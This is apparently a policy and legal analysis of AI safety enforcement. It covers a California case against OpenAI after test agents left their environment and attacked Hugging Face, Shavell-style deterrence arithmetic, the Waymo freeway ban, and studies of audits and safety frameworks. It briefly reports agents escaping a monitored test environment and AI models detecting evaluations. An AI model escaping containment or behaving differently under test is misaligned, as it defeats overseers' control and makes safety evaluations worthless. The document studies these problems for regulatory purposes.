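The order is likely to matter most. To get one, the state will have to show that the danger continues, and OpenAI can dispute this by pointing to its new safeguards. The October report about disabled monitoring is a good answer because it concerns a problem that OpenAI disclosed months after the attack. The state should also ask for specific measures. A requirement to test "safely" would invite the objection that defeated the FTC's order against LabMD, while a rule that a person must respond to certain alerts within an hour would be easier to enforce.

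The penalties depend on what the court counts as violations. A few dozen incidents would cost OpenAI almost nothing, but the total could grow quickly if the court counted repeated misleading statements, as California's courts did with Johnson & Johnson.

Disgorgement is harder to calculate. A state law in force since 2024 lets the attorney general seek it in unfair competition cases. But a laboratory test earns no revenue by itself, so the state would have to trace profits to another source, such as subscriptions that OpenAI sold through false assurances, or products it developed faster by skimping on safeguards. The profits from faster development would be very difficult to measure.

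### If an auditor had found the problem first

Suppose an outside auditor had inspected OpenAI's testing in June 2026 and found the weaknesses that California now alleges, along with the same public assurances about security. Suppose also that no agent had left the test environment and that OpenAI had carried on as before. What could the state still prove?

The claim about misleading promises would survive almost unchanged. If OpenAI was telling the public that its testing was secure and closely monitored, that was already misleading in June. Without the attack, the state would lose a vivid example, but the audit report might be better evidence because it would describe the safeguards directly. A court could find the promises too vague in either case.

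In June, before the attack, a claim of an unlawful practice would depend on which other law OpenAI was accused of breaking. A breach of its SB 53 framework would be just as unlawful then as after the attack, but a hacking law would not support the claim because no hacking would have occurred. Hacking laws are awkward to apply even after the July attack, since California's main computer crime statute covers people who knowingly access a system without permission, and OpenAI says it did not know what its agents were doing.

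Without the attack, the claim of unfairness would be considerably weaker. The state could still argue that substantial injury was likely, but it would need experts to predict what the agents might do if they escaped, and OpenAI would hire its own experts to dispute those predictions. The attack gave the state an example to use in place of much of that argument.

Public nuisance would be the claim most likely to fail. Bonta could compare the laboratory to a badly kept store of explosives, which courts have sometimes treated as a public nuisance before anything exploded. He could also argue that the danger was already costing the public money. The state argues in its complaint that businesses and governments should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments, and they might have to pay even if no attack ever reached them. But they already have to defend themselves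 against human hackers, and it would be hard to work out how much of their spending was due to OpenAI. If nothing had escaped, a judge would probably see the claim as a fear about the future.

A court might therefore have to base any order to change the tests on OpenAI's promises. That would limit the order, because OpenAI could correct any deception by withdrawing the promises, without changing the laboratory. The state would need one of its other claims, or a statute that requires secure testing, to make the company fix the laboratory.

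The invented auditor also makes violations easier to detect than they were in this case, because California's attorney general had no inspector inside OpenAI. The state doesn't need a victim to prove that OpenAI broke its promises, but it might never have investigated them if Hugging Face had not noticed the attack.

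## When do penalties for conduct deter better than liability for harm?

California sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face. The public would have gained more if the threat of a lawsuit had made the company secure its laboratory before the attack. Economists study this effect, called deterrence, by asking what a firm that cared only about money would do under each legal rule. Managers also care about their reputations and usually about other people, so the law adds to motives they already have.

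### Shavell's conditions applied to AI

For AI developers, Shavell's four conditions (knowledge of the risk, ability to pay, likelihood of a lawsuit and enforcement cost) point in different directions.

Shavell uses an exposed live wire to show why knowledge matters. If the state doesn't know how likely someone is to step on the wire, it can't set a sensible fine for leaving it exposed, but it can make the owner pay if someone is hurt. Penalties for conduct work better if the state knows that an insecticide causes cancer and the user does not, because liability does little to make people guard against a danger they don't know about.

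AI developers are mostly like the owner of the wire. They have the model, the test results and the logs, so an agency that wrote detailed testing rules would often be guessing. But developers' knowledge has limits, and Anthropic has warned investors that it may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are. A government might know more about some dangers, such as which step in making a biological weapon terrorists find hardest. The government could tell the developer, unless the information was too secret to share.

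A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause, and liability beyond its assets does not deter it. Shavell (1983) points out in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that even a large firm can often do far more damage than its assets would cover. A frontier developer might easily afford to compensate a hundred bereaved families but be unable to pay for the harm from a pandemic.

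Victims may also never sue, especially if the harm is hard to trace or spread over many people. The families in the ChatGPT cases have transcripts, but the victims of an attack planned on a private computer might not know that the attacker had used AI.

Liability costs less to enforce, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while inspectors must also check firms that would never have had an accident. Shavell imagines preventing bad driving by putting a police officer in every car, which would be far too expensive. Inspecting frontier developers is much more practical because there are few of them, though the inspectors would need rare and expensive skills.

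Liability therefore suits many everyday AI harms, where the developer knows its product and can pay for the damage, and where the victims are identifiable and have a reason to sue. Regulation suits catastrophes better, mainly because a developer could not pay for the damage. In a 1984 article, Shavell found a similar division in existing law, which leaves typical accidents largely to the courts but directly regulates many serious hazards to health and the environment.

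### When does each threat work?

Suppose a precaution costs *c* a year and lowers the yearly chance of a disaster from *p₀* to *p₁*. The disaster would do harm *h*, the firm has assets *y*, and *t* is the chance that victims trace the harm to the firm and win in court. Under harm-based liability, the firm takes the precaution if

*(p₀ − p₁) × t × min(h, y) ≥ c*

Here the firm pays victims min(*h*, *y*), the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets, because it cannot pay more than it has. The left side is the average amount the precaution saves the firm in these payments.

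In a simple version of Shavell's 1983 model, a firm chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, to minimise *x + p(x) × t × min(h, y)*, where *p(x)* is the probability of harm, *t* is the probability that victims sue, *h* is the size of the harm and *y* is the most the firm can pay. The socially best level of care minimises *x + p(x)h*. The two match only if victims always sue and the firm can always pay in full. Otherwise the firm takes too little care.

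A conduct-based fine *F*, which the authority detects and imposes with probability *q*, works if

*q × F ≥ c*

The fine a firm expects for skipping a precaution does not depend on the size or probability of the disaster. The authority still has to estimate both to decide whether the precaution is worth requiring, but it does not need those estimates to enforce the rule. A fine can also influence a manager who thinks warnings about AI are exaggerated. Under liability, that manager would multiply the firm's possible losses by a probability close to zero and do nothing.

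In an example from Shavell's 2003 chapter, an act earns someone 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. Liability deters this person only if they have at least 500 to lose, since 10% of 500 is 50. A certain fine of 100, equal to the expected harm, deters anyone with assets of at least 50. If the chance of harm were 1%, liability would deter only people with at least 5,000, which is more than the harm itself, so it would deter nobody. (In that case the expected harm would be only 10, and society would want the act to go ahead.)

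### A $300 million precaution

Suppose a $1 trillion catastrophe has a 0.2% chance of happening each year, and a developer can cut that to 0.1% by spending $300 million a year on a precaution. The precaution reduces expected harm by $1 billion a year, so its net benefit to society is $700 million a year.

In a catastrophe the developer would lose all its assets, which are worth $20 billion, so the precaution reduces its expected liability by only 0.1% of $20 billion, or $20 million. If victims could trace the harm half the time, the saving would be $10 million. A developer that cared only about money would not spend $300 million to save either amount.

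Now suppose the law requires the precaution and the authority catches 30% of the developers that skip it. To deter them, the fine has to be at least $300 million divided by 0.3, which is $1 billion. The developer can afford that, so the threat is credible.

| Threat | What the developer would pay | How much the precaution lowers the chance of paying | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability, always traced | $20 billion | 0.1 percentage points | $20 million |
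| Liability, traced half the time | $20 billion | 0.05 points | $10 million |
| One violation at $1 million | $1 million | 30 points | $300,000 |
| Fine of $1 billion | $1 billion | 30 points | $300 million |
| Fine of 3% of $60 billion turnover | $1.8 billion | 30 points | $540 million |

The precaution pays for itself only in the last two rows.

These results depend heavily on the developer's size. Liability alone would be enough to make a developer take this precaution if it had $300 billion to lose, or $600 billion if victims traced the harm only half the time. A developer with $100 billion would save only $100 million by taking the precaution and would still skip it. A company the size of Alphabet could have enough reason to take it without any fine, unless it kept its AI work in a subsidiary whose debts it did not have to pay.

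Fines run into the same problem if detection is poor. If the authority caught 5% of violators, the fine would have to be $6 billion. If it caught 1%, the fine would have to be $30 billion, which is more than this developer has. Better detection allows smaller fines, which is a good argument for the outside audits that Illinois will require.

Ordering the developer to give up the $300 million it had saved would not be enough to deter it. A 30% chance of that order would cost the developer only $90 million on average, so skipping the precaution would still be profitable.

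An authority may also fine a developer that complied, particularly if the rule is ambiguous, as the Midas Project's dispute with OpenAI suggests some frameworks are. If compliant developers had a 10% chance of a mistaken fine, taking the precaution would lower the chance of being fined by only 20 percentage points, from 30% to 10%. The fine would then have to be $1.5 billion to make the precaution worthwhile.

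### Are the fines large enough?

California's $1 million cap is a thousandth of the fine needed in this example, but it can still deter violations that are cheap to avoid. If a safety report costs $100,000 to prepare, a 30% chance of a $1 million penalty is a good reason to publish it. SB 53's penalties are therefore much better suited to making developers publish documents than to making them keep expensive promises. A public finding that a developer broke its safety promises might cost it more in lost customers than the penalty would, but that depends on how much customers care.

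The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be enough to deter a developer with a turnover of $60 billion, if the Commission were willing to impose more than half of it. Even the maximum would be too small for a developer with a turnover below about $33 billion.

California could reach $1 billion in penalties only if a court found 1,000 violations, and SB 53 doesn't specify how to count them. If the court counted each skipped test once, the total would fall far short of $1 billion. If it counted each day without the test, the maximum would pass $1 billion in a little under three years. If it counted each customer, the maximum for a million customers would be $1 trillion, which a court would probably hold violates the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

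In the Johnson & Johnson case, the courts counted how often the company had circulated misleading material. That method would suit a false safety claim that a developer repeated in thousands of advertisements, but it does not suit a one-time failure to run a test.

The counting method also affects what a developer does after its first violation. If a court would count all skipped tests as one violation, a developer that has skipped one can skip the rest without further penalty. Counting each test gives it a reason to run the others, and counting each day gives it a reason to run a missed test late. A legislature could avoid much of the uncertainty about counting by setting the maximum penalty as a share of turnover, as the EU does, or as a multiple of what the developer saved.

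### What if the required precaution does nothing?

Suppose the regulator is wrong, and the $300 million precaution leaves the chance of a catastrophe at 0.2%. The developer still buys it to avoid the $1 billion fine, which depends only on compliance, and society loses $300 million a year for nothing. If five developers have to comply, the loss is $1.5 billion a year. Under liability, a developer that knew the precaution was useless would not buy it.

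This is the main drawback of punishing conduct, but a rule can do more good than harm even if the regulator isn't certain the precaution works. If the precaution has a probability *r* of working, its expected benefit is *r* × $1 billion and its cost is $300 million, so the rule is worth having if *r* is above 30%. A regulator that was wrong two times out of three would still do slightly more good than harm on average. If the catastrophe would cost $400 billion instead of $1 trillion, *r* would have to be above 75%.

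Anthropic argued in 2024 that nobody yet knew which AI safety precautions worked. The arithmetic suggests that this is a strong objection to expensive rules against moderate harms and a weaker one to rules against the worst harms. But the arithmetic leaves out the possibility that a rule makes a catastrophe more likely by taking engineers away from a useful precaution to carry out a useless one.

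Even a sound rule will not suit every firm. In Shavell's 1983 model, the regulator cannot see how dangerous each firm is, so it sets a single standard that suits the average one. Safer firms then spend too much on care and more dangerous firms spend too little.

### Why regulation and liability can work better together

A legal system can correct some of this by using both methods. In Shavell's model, a firm that must meet a standard and also pay for any harm will take more care than the standard requires if the threat of liability makes that worthwhile. Dangerous firms therefore do more than the minimum, so the regulator can set the minimum lower than it would without liability, which saves safer firms some money.

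Suppose a small developer and a large one can each choose no testing, basic testing for $5 million or full testing for $12 million. The chance of an accident is 10% with no testing, 2% with basic testing and 1% with full testing. An accident would do $100 million of harm if the small developer caused it and $2 billion if the large one did. Both could pay for the harm, but victims win in court only half the time. The table adds the cost of testing to the expected harm, in millions of dollars.

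| Rule | Small developer | Large developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full testing required, no liability | 13 | 32 | 45 |
| Liability only | 10 | 32 | 42 |
| Basic testing required, plus liability | 7 | 32 | 39 |

If regulation is the only tool, requiring full testing is better than requiring basic testing because full testing matters greatly for the large developer, even though it wastes money at the small one. If liability is the only tool, the large developer chooses full testing, but the small one does no testing because its victims often fail in court. Requiring basic testing and keeping liability gives the best result for both.

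Combining liability with regulation does not always help. If firms can always pay and victims always sue, Shavell finds that liability alone is best. If firms can pay very little of the harm, or victims hardly ever sue, liability adds nothing to regulation. The $1 trillion catastrophe is close to this second case, because $20 million of expected liability would not persuade a developer to do much more than the rules required. The threat of a lawsuit still helps deter smaller harms that the developer could pay for.

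In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) also argue for combining regulation with liability, because firms often cannot predict how much care a court will demand in a negligence case. A firm that is only slightly unsure may take too much care, since a little extra greatly improves its chance of winning. A firm that is very unsure takes too little, since a little extra barely changes its chances and it might get away with carelessness. A regulatory minimum helps in the second case. Like Shavell, they conclude that the minimum should be lower than it would be if regulation were used alone.

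This reason applies to AI developers too, because negligence law for AI is very uncertain. California already combines penalties for conduct with liability for harm, since SB 53 leaves tort law in place. These models give the state a good reason to keep both. If following a framework protected a developer from lawsuits, the most dangerous developers would lose their reason to do more than their frameworks required.

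*Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell 2011) compares liability with a tax on risky activity rather than with a safety standard. To set the tax correctly, the state has to estimate the expected harm, whereas under liability the firm pays for the harm that occurs. Shavell therefore recommends using liability fully and adding a tax only to cover cases in which nobody would sue. For a frontier developer, setting that tax would require estimating the chance of catastrophe, which experts disagree about.

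### Taking Waymo off the freeways

An authority can also order a firm to stop an activity until it fixes the problem. Shavell suggests such an injunction for a firm that could do great harm but has few assets, because a financial penalty would hardly deter it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has a similar power over driverless cars and used it in November 2026 against Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company.

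On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the next day another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the DMV restricted Waymo's permits, barring its driverless cars from every freeway in the state. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) notes that the order covers both its commercial permit and its permit for driverless testing. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

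Milder measures had already failed. The DMV told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that it had imposed restrictions after similar incidents on 18 May. Waymo paused its freeway rides that month, and in June it recalled thousands of cars to install a software fix. By then, federal regulators had counted 13 cases of Waymo cars entering construction zones in April and May. Holt (2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*) reported the return of freeway rides on 29 July, just over three months before the cars drove into the closure near Burlingame.

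Waymo said the California incidents involved no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). The California DMV did not need a collision or injury to act. It called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", and "imminent hazard" is the test in regulations it had adopted in April. The legal basis is therefore very probably sections 228.22(c) and 228.24(b)(9), which let the DMV immediately restrict a commercial permit, including by type of road, if it finds such a hazard.

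California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an imminent hazard as an operating condition that creates a "substantial likelihood" that a severe injury may occur if the company keeps operating while the DMV investigates. This standard requires likely harm. The DMV's evidence was that Waymo's cars kept entering places where people were working, even after the company had tried to fix the problem.

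The same regulations cover process violations. The DMV can suspend a company's permit immediately if the company misrepresents safety information, or after 30 days' notice if it ignores a request for information. The DMV doesn't have to show that either violation made a crash more likely.

A company can request a hearing within five days of receiving an immediate restriction, and the DMV must hold the hearing within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. To have it lifted, the company must submit data showing, to the DMV's satisfaction, how it has dealt with the problem. Potter reports that the DMV has given no timeline.

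This arrangement avoids some of the difficulties with fines. The DMV doesn't have to work out how large a penalty would deter Waymo, or design the software fix itself. Waymo knows much more about its own cars than the DMV does, and it now has to use that knowledge to convince the regulator. It also loses freeway business every day until it does, so it has a reason to fix the problem quickly and effectively.

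Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Lansing (2026), in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, cites the transport journalist Andrew Hawkins, who thinks Waymo fears that losing its reputation for safety would endanger its expansion plans, including in London and Japan. The order may therefore have had a much larger effect than its legal force would suggest.

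A mistaken order, like a mistaken safety rule, can do harm. Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that were true on freeways, an order that moved its passengers into ordinary cars could cause more injuries than it prevented. But the figure is the company's own and covers all of Waymo's driverless miles, so it is weak evidence about construction zones on freeways.

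The DMV limited the disruption by letting Waymo's cars keep driving on other streets. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists such targeted restrictions among the changes the agency made in April. The DMV went further in 2023 against Waymo's rival Cruise, suspending all its driverless permits after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. The agency did so partly because, it said, Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis about a year later.

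Lansing contrasts Waymo with AI developers, whose agents can break laws online without comparable regulatory oversight. Waymo needs a permit to put driverless cars on California's roads, and the DMV can restrict it. Waymo's mistakes also happen in public, and one post of the Interstate 280 video had nearly 1.8 million views. A frontier developer needs no permit from California to train or release a model, and outsiders cannot see most of its experiments. If the developer has already let the public download the model, an order to stop distributing it will not remove existing copies. The DMV itself ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways until it had made this safe, but California's attorney general would have to persuade a judge to order OpenAI to stop its tests until it had made them safe.

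## Do process rules make firms safer or only produce paperwork?

Calculations about fines are based on the assumption that obeying a safety rule makes a firm safer. Researchers have tested this in factories, chemical plants and hiring departments. In some places, injuries or pollution fell. In others, firms mostly produced documents or failed to produce even the documents.

### Random inspections and workplace injuries

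The best evidence comes from workplace safety. Inspectors usually go where somebody has complained or been hurt, and injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year anyway, so the effect of inspections is hard to measure. But from 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, picked some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that Cal/OSHA had inspected at random with 409 similar ones it had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Levine (2012) told Congress that the improvement lasted at least five years. The researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of the firms' own injury logs because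 inspectors often make firms keep better logs, which can make a workplace look more dangerous.

They also tested the complaint that inspections destroy jobs. They estimated that inspections raised employment by 2.7%, with an interval from a 0.5% fall to a 5.8% rise. This makes a large job loss unlikely, though it doesn't show that inspections create jobs. About 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

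Cal/OSHA chose firms to inspect at random, but the researchers did not have the list it drew from, so they matched each inspected firm with another in the same industry and region. Because this comparison group was not random, the Department of Labor's review of the study rates its causal evidence as "moderate".

Later studies of federal inspections had similar results. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used a federal programme that allocated some inspections at random. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that funded the study, says the workplaces in the trial had two to four times the average injury rate. The study found that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a drop of 9%, and that better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and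 Singleton, 2019) compared workplaces on either side of the injury rate that triggered an inspection, and also found that inspections reduced injuries.

So enforcing safety rules before anyone is hurt can prevent ordinary injuries. The studies don't show whether the threat of a fine or the inspector's advice prevented them. They also provide little evidence about catastrophes, because they could detect an effect only where injuries are common. Suppose each firm had a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe every year, and an inspection halved it. Over five years, 409 uninspected firms would have about four catastrophes and 409 inspected firms about two, a difference that could be due to chance. Twelve AI developers would have an expected 0.12 catastrophes without inspection and 0.06 with it, so there would probably be none in either case.

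A company can reduce common injuries, such as falls from ladders, while the danger of a disaster grows. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. A panel led by James Baker, the former secretary of state, found that BP had treated its improving record on personal injuries as a sign that the refinery's processes were safe.

### Making firms write their own plans

Cal/OSHA inspectors often enforce specific rules that the government wrote, such as a requirement to guard a saw. But SB 53 leaves most of the rules' content to the developer. This is a form of management-based regulation, which requires a firm to plan how it will meet a public goal but lets it choose the methods.

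*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) contrasts management-based rules with two older approaches, in which a government either specifies the equipment a firm must use or limits results, such as the amount of a chemical in waste water. Under a management-based rule for food, a fish processor has to work out where contamination could get in, set limits such as a maximum storage temperature, check that they are met, and record what it did when something went wrong. The inspector reviews the plan and the records.

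Process rules make sense when firms differ too much for one technical rule and the government can't easily measure the result. Both are true of frontier AI. But if the government can't measure the result, it will also struggle to tell a good plan from a bad one. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge this difficulty, noting how ambiguous "good management" is.

Planning rules can still work. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) studied 14 states that required plants using toxic chemicals to review their production and set goals for reducing risk. Plants under these rules cut reported toxic releases by roughly 30% more than comparable plants elsewhere, though the effect faded after about six years. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which also used differences between states, found strong evidence that pollution-prevention programmes can affect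 toxic releases.

The plants reported their own releases, which is a reason for some caution. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, think such strategies deserve more use but are too unreliable to be society's main protection for the environment.

California requires every employer to have a programme for finding and removing hazards. According to Medical Xpress (2012), a RAND Corporation study found fewer injuries only at businesses that inspectors had cited for breaking the rule's more specific requirements. Injury rates there fell by more than 20% over two years. Inspectors often checked only the written document, and the study's lead author, John Mendeloff, thought this was the main reason the programme achieved so little overall.

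An attorney general who checked only that a developer had published a framework would repeat that mistake. Chemical plant managers can also tell more easily than AI developers whether their plans work. A manager who plans to waste less solvent can see the result within months, and may save money. A developer with a plan to prevent a biological attack will see no attack in most years, whether or not the plan works.

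### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how little a process rule can achieve. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen candidates have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify applicants. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law relies on publicity to push employers towards fairer tools and doesn't ban biased ones.

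For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers couldn't call this widespread noncompliance because the law leaves so much to the employer's judgment.

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a human decision. Suppose two firms buy the same software for scoring applicants. One interviews the ten highest scorers, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score the same weight as references and experience, so it does not. If neither posts an audit report, an outsider cannot tell which has broken the law. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

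The published audits may not be typical either. Auditors compare how often a tool selects people from different groups, and a ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports were below it. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it, and by November 2024 Gerchick et al. (2025) could find only 44 public audit reports. Not posting an audit could be rational, since a bad result might help a rejected applicant sue for far more than the city's fine.

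The city did little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the department that enforces the law and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible problems. They also tested the complaints system by calling the city's hotline, and 75% of those calls never reached the department.

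Neither study measured whether employers discriminated less, so the law could have done some good that nobody recorded. The law is also a poor guide to catastrophes, because a biased hiring tool affects thousands of applicants and leaves data behind. But the lesson about discretion applies to AI developers. SB 53 leaves less doubt about who is covered, because it uses numerical thresholds for computing power and revenue, but its reporting rule for deceptive models has a similar weakness. If a developer files no report, the state can't tell whether nothing happened or the developer decided that any increase in catastrophic risk was not material.

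### When procedures stand in for results

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a subtler failure called symbolic compliance, in which firms do set up procedures and courts give those procedures too much credit. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned job discrimination but did not explain in detail what employers had to do. Companies responded with equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Others copied them, and judges eventually began to treat having such procedures as evidence of fair treatment.

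In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues examined 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' procedures without asking whether those procedures worked, so the law's meaning came partly from the companies it was supposed to control.

The law professor Ari Waldman, in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), argues that the same thing is happening to privacy law, where companies can point to privacy officers, impact assessments and outside reviews. A 2012 FTC order, for example, made Facebook hire an outside firm to assess its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC found the programme effective for the two years to February 2017, although Facebook already knew during that time that a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained data about its users. Despite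 the favourable assessment, Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion over charges that it had broken the order.

An AI developer could offer its safety framework to a jury as proof that it took reasonable care. The jury would need to ask what the framework changed, because it is weak evidence of care if the developer would have released the same model on the same day without it.

Edelman and Waldman have identified a real danger, but they haven't shown that procedures are generally ineffective. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Training managers to be less biased did little to bring women and Black workers into management, while making a person or committee responsible for the problem did considerably more, although a lawyer could cite either procedure in a brief.

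One remedy is to test results instead of reading documents. New York could send matched fictional applications through a hiring tool and see which ones it rejects. The AI Office could try to get a model to produce dangerous instructions. Firms can cheat on these tests too. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it. The deception came to light after researchers measured emissions on the road. AI models can sometimes detect tests too. For catastrophes, inspectors can test only for warning signs, such as whether a model explains how to grow a pathogen.

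Independent audits are another remedy, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that their accuracy depends heavily on who pays the auditor. Industrial plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when actual emissions were higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan gave some plants randomly assigned auditors, paid them from a central fund and sometimes checked their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was complying, and the plants then polluted less. Illinois bars a frontier developer from tying an auditor's pay to the findings, but the developer still hires the auditor. The Gujarat result suggests that the state should choose the auditor.

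Surprise inspections would make it harder for firms to clean up just before a visit, but more visits alone may not help much. When the same four researchers got Gujarat's regulator to double its inspections of some plants and assign the extra visits at random, compliance rose only slightly. The regulator had already been visiting the worst polluters. Frontier developers are few enough for an inspector to visit them all, so knowing what to look for matters more than choosing which to visit.

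### Does liability for harm do any better?

Comparing process rules in practice with liability in theory would be unfair, because the evidence that liability makes people careful is also mixed.

Much of the evidence comes from medicine. Five American states capped some malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005. Zabinski and Black, in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), found that hospital patient safety in those states gradually got worse compared with other states, as one would expect if the threat of lawsuits had been preventing mistakes. Frakes and Gruber, in *Defensive Medicine* (2019), studied US military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue over careless treatment but family members treated there could. The hospitals spent about 5% less on inpatient care for patients who could not sue, with no measurable harm to their health, so some of the care that liability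 encourages seems to be wasted.

Studies of driving also disagree. Several states adopted no-fault insurance, which limits lawsuits between drivers after an accident. Cohen and Dehejia found in 2004 that these laws led to more traffic deaths, while Loughran, writing for RAND in 2001, found no significant effect on accidents.

In *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?* (2012), Cardi, Penfield and Yoon surveyed about 700 law students on how likely they would be to take various risks under different legal rules. The threat of criminal punishment made the students more cautious, but the threat of being sued made little difference. This is only weak evidence for conduct-based enforcement, because a company with a legal department may respond quite differently from a student filling in a questionnaire.

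Liability probably deters some harm, particularly where injuries are frequent and victims sue. No comparable study tests whether it prevents catastrophes that a firm could not pay for, and the same shortage of cases would make such a study infeasible. The evidence from random workplace inspections is stronger than any available on liability, but it also concerns ordinary accidents.

### Do AI developers keep their promises?

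Most studies of frontier developers examine what the companies have written, because outsiders can see little else. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median. The low scores show that many companies had promised little, but a company with a weak framework could still have followed it fully.

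Developers also revise their promises. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn of each important change. For 64% of these changes, the account did not say what had changed and in which direction. About half of those were covered only by a broad category, and the rest were not mentioned. For example, Google DeepMind removed a "2x" figure from its threshold for AI that speeds up research, leaving only "substantially accelerating", while its announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

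Zhu also found that 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and that companies were more open about strengthening commitments than about weakening them. The 75% falls to just under half if 173 new commitments are included. The 64% excludes five revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit. AI models did much of the coding and all of the independent checks, and they often disagreed about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change.

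SB 53's duty to justify changes has not obviously helped. Companies failed to identify 67% of the changes in revisions completed after the law took effect and 60% in earlier ones, but there were too few revisions to show a trend. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each change and its direction. That seems an easy improvement, and a regulator could check the list against the text in an afternoon.

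Some of these retreats are on important subjects. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if they approached certain dangers. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules. Its index is not an audit of legal compliance, and weakening a pledge would not normally break SB 53.

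There is less evidence about conduct. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that 16 companies had done what they promised the Biden administration in 2023. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%. But a company scored zero whenever the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and companies have good reason not to publish how they guard their weights. The low score may partly reflect secrecy, so it is roughly comparable to New York's missing audits.

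A legal duty does not guarantee better results. California requires data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, to publish figures on five types of consumer request about personal data. *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026) found that 45 days after the deadline, only 9% had reported all five, despite more than three years' notice. Just over 50% had reported even the most commonly reported type. Frontier developers are fewer and more closely watched than data brokers, so they will probably publish what the law plainly requires, but it is less certain that what they publish will be true.

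Few outsiders can check whether developers follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outside assessments of this remained limited, partly because there were no standard external audits. The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI had to rely on the company's own publications.

The problem is worst for models that only a company's own staff use. SB 53 already requires confidential quarterly reports to the state on catastrophic risk from internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that developers could understate these risks if no outsider can check, but argues that they have little incentive to, because regulators could later use the written record against them. This is too optimistic, because a false report is risky only if somebody learns the truth, and a developer that expects no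 inspection may not worry much about that.

AI developers have recently begun to give outside evaluators internal access. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access to their most capable internal models for a joint report on risk, and let it publish without their approval. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators working inside developers publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and that developers have no power to block the findings. It notes that METR's report did not mark every place where it left out supporting context.

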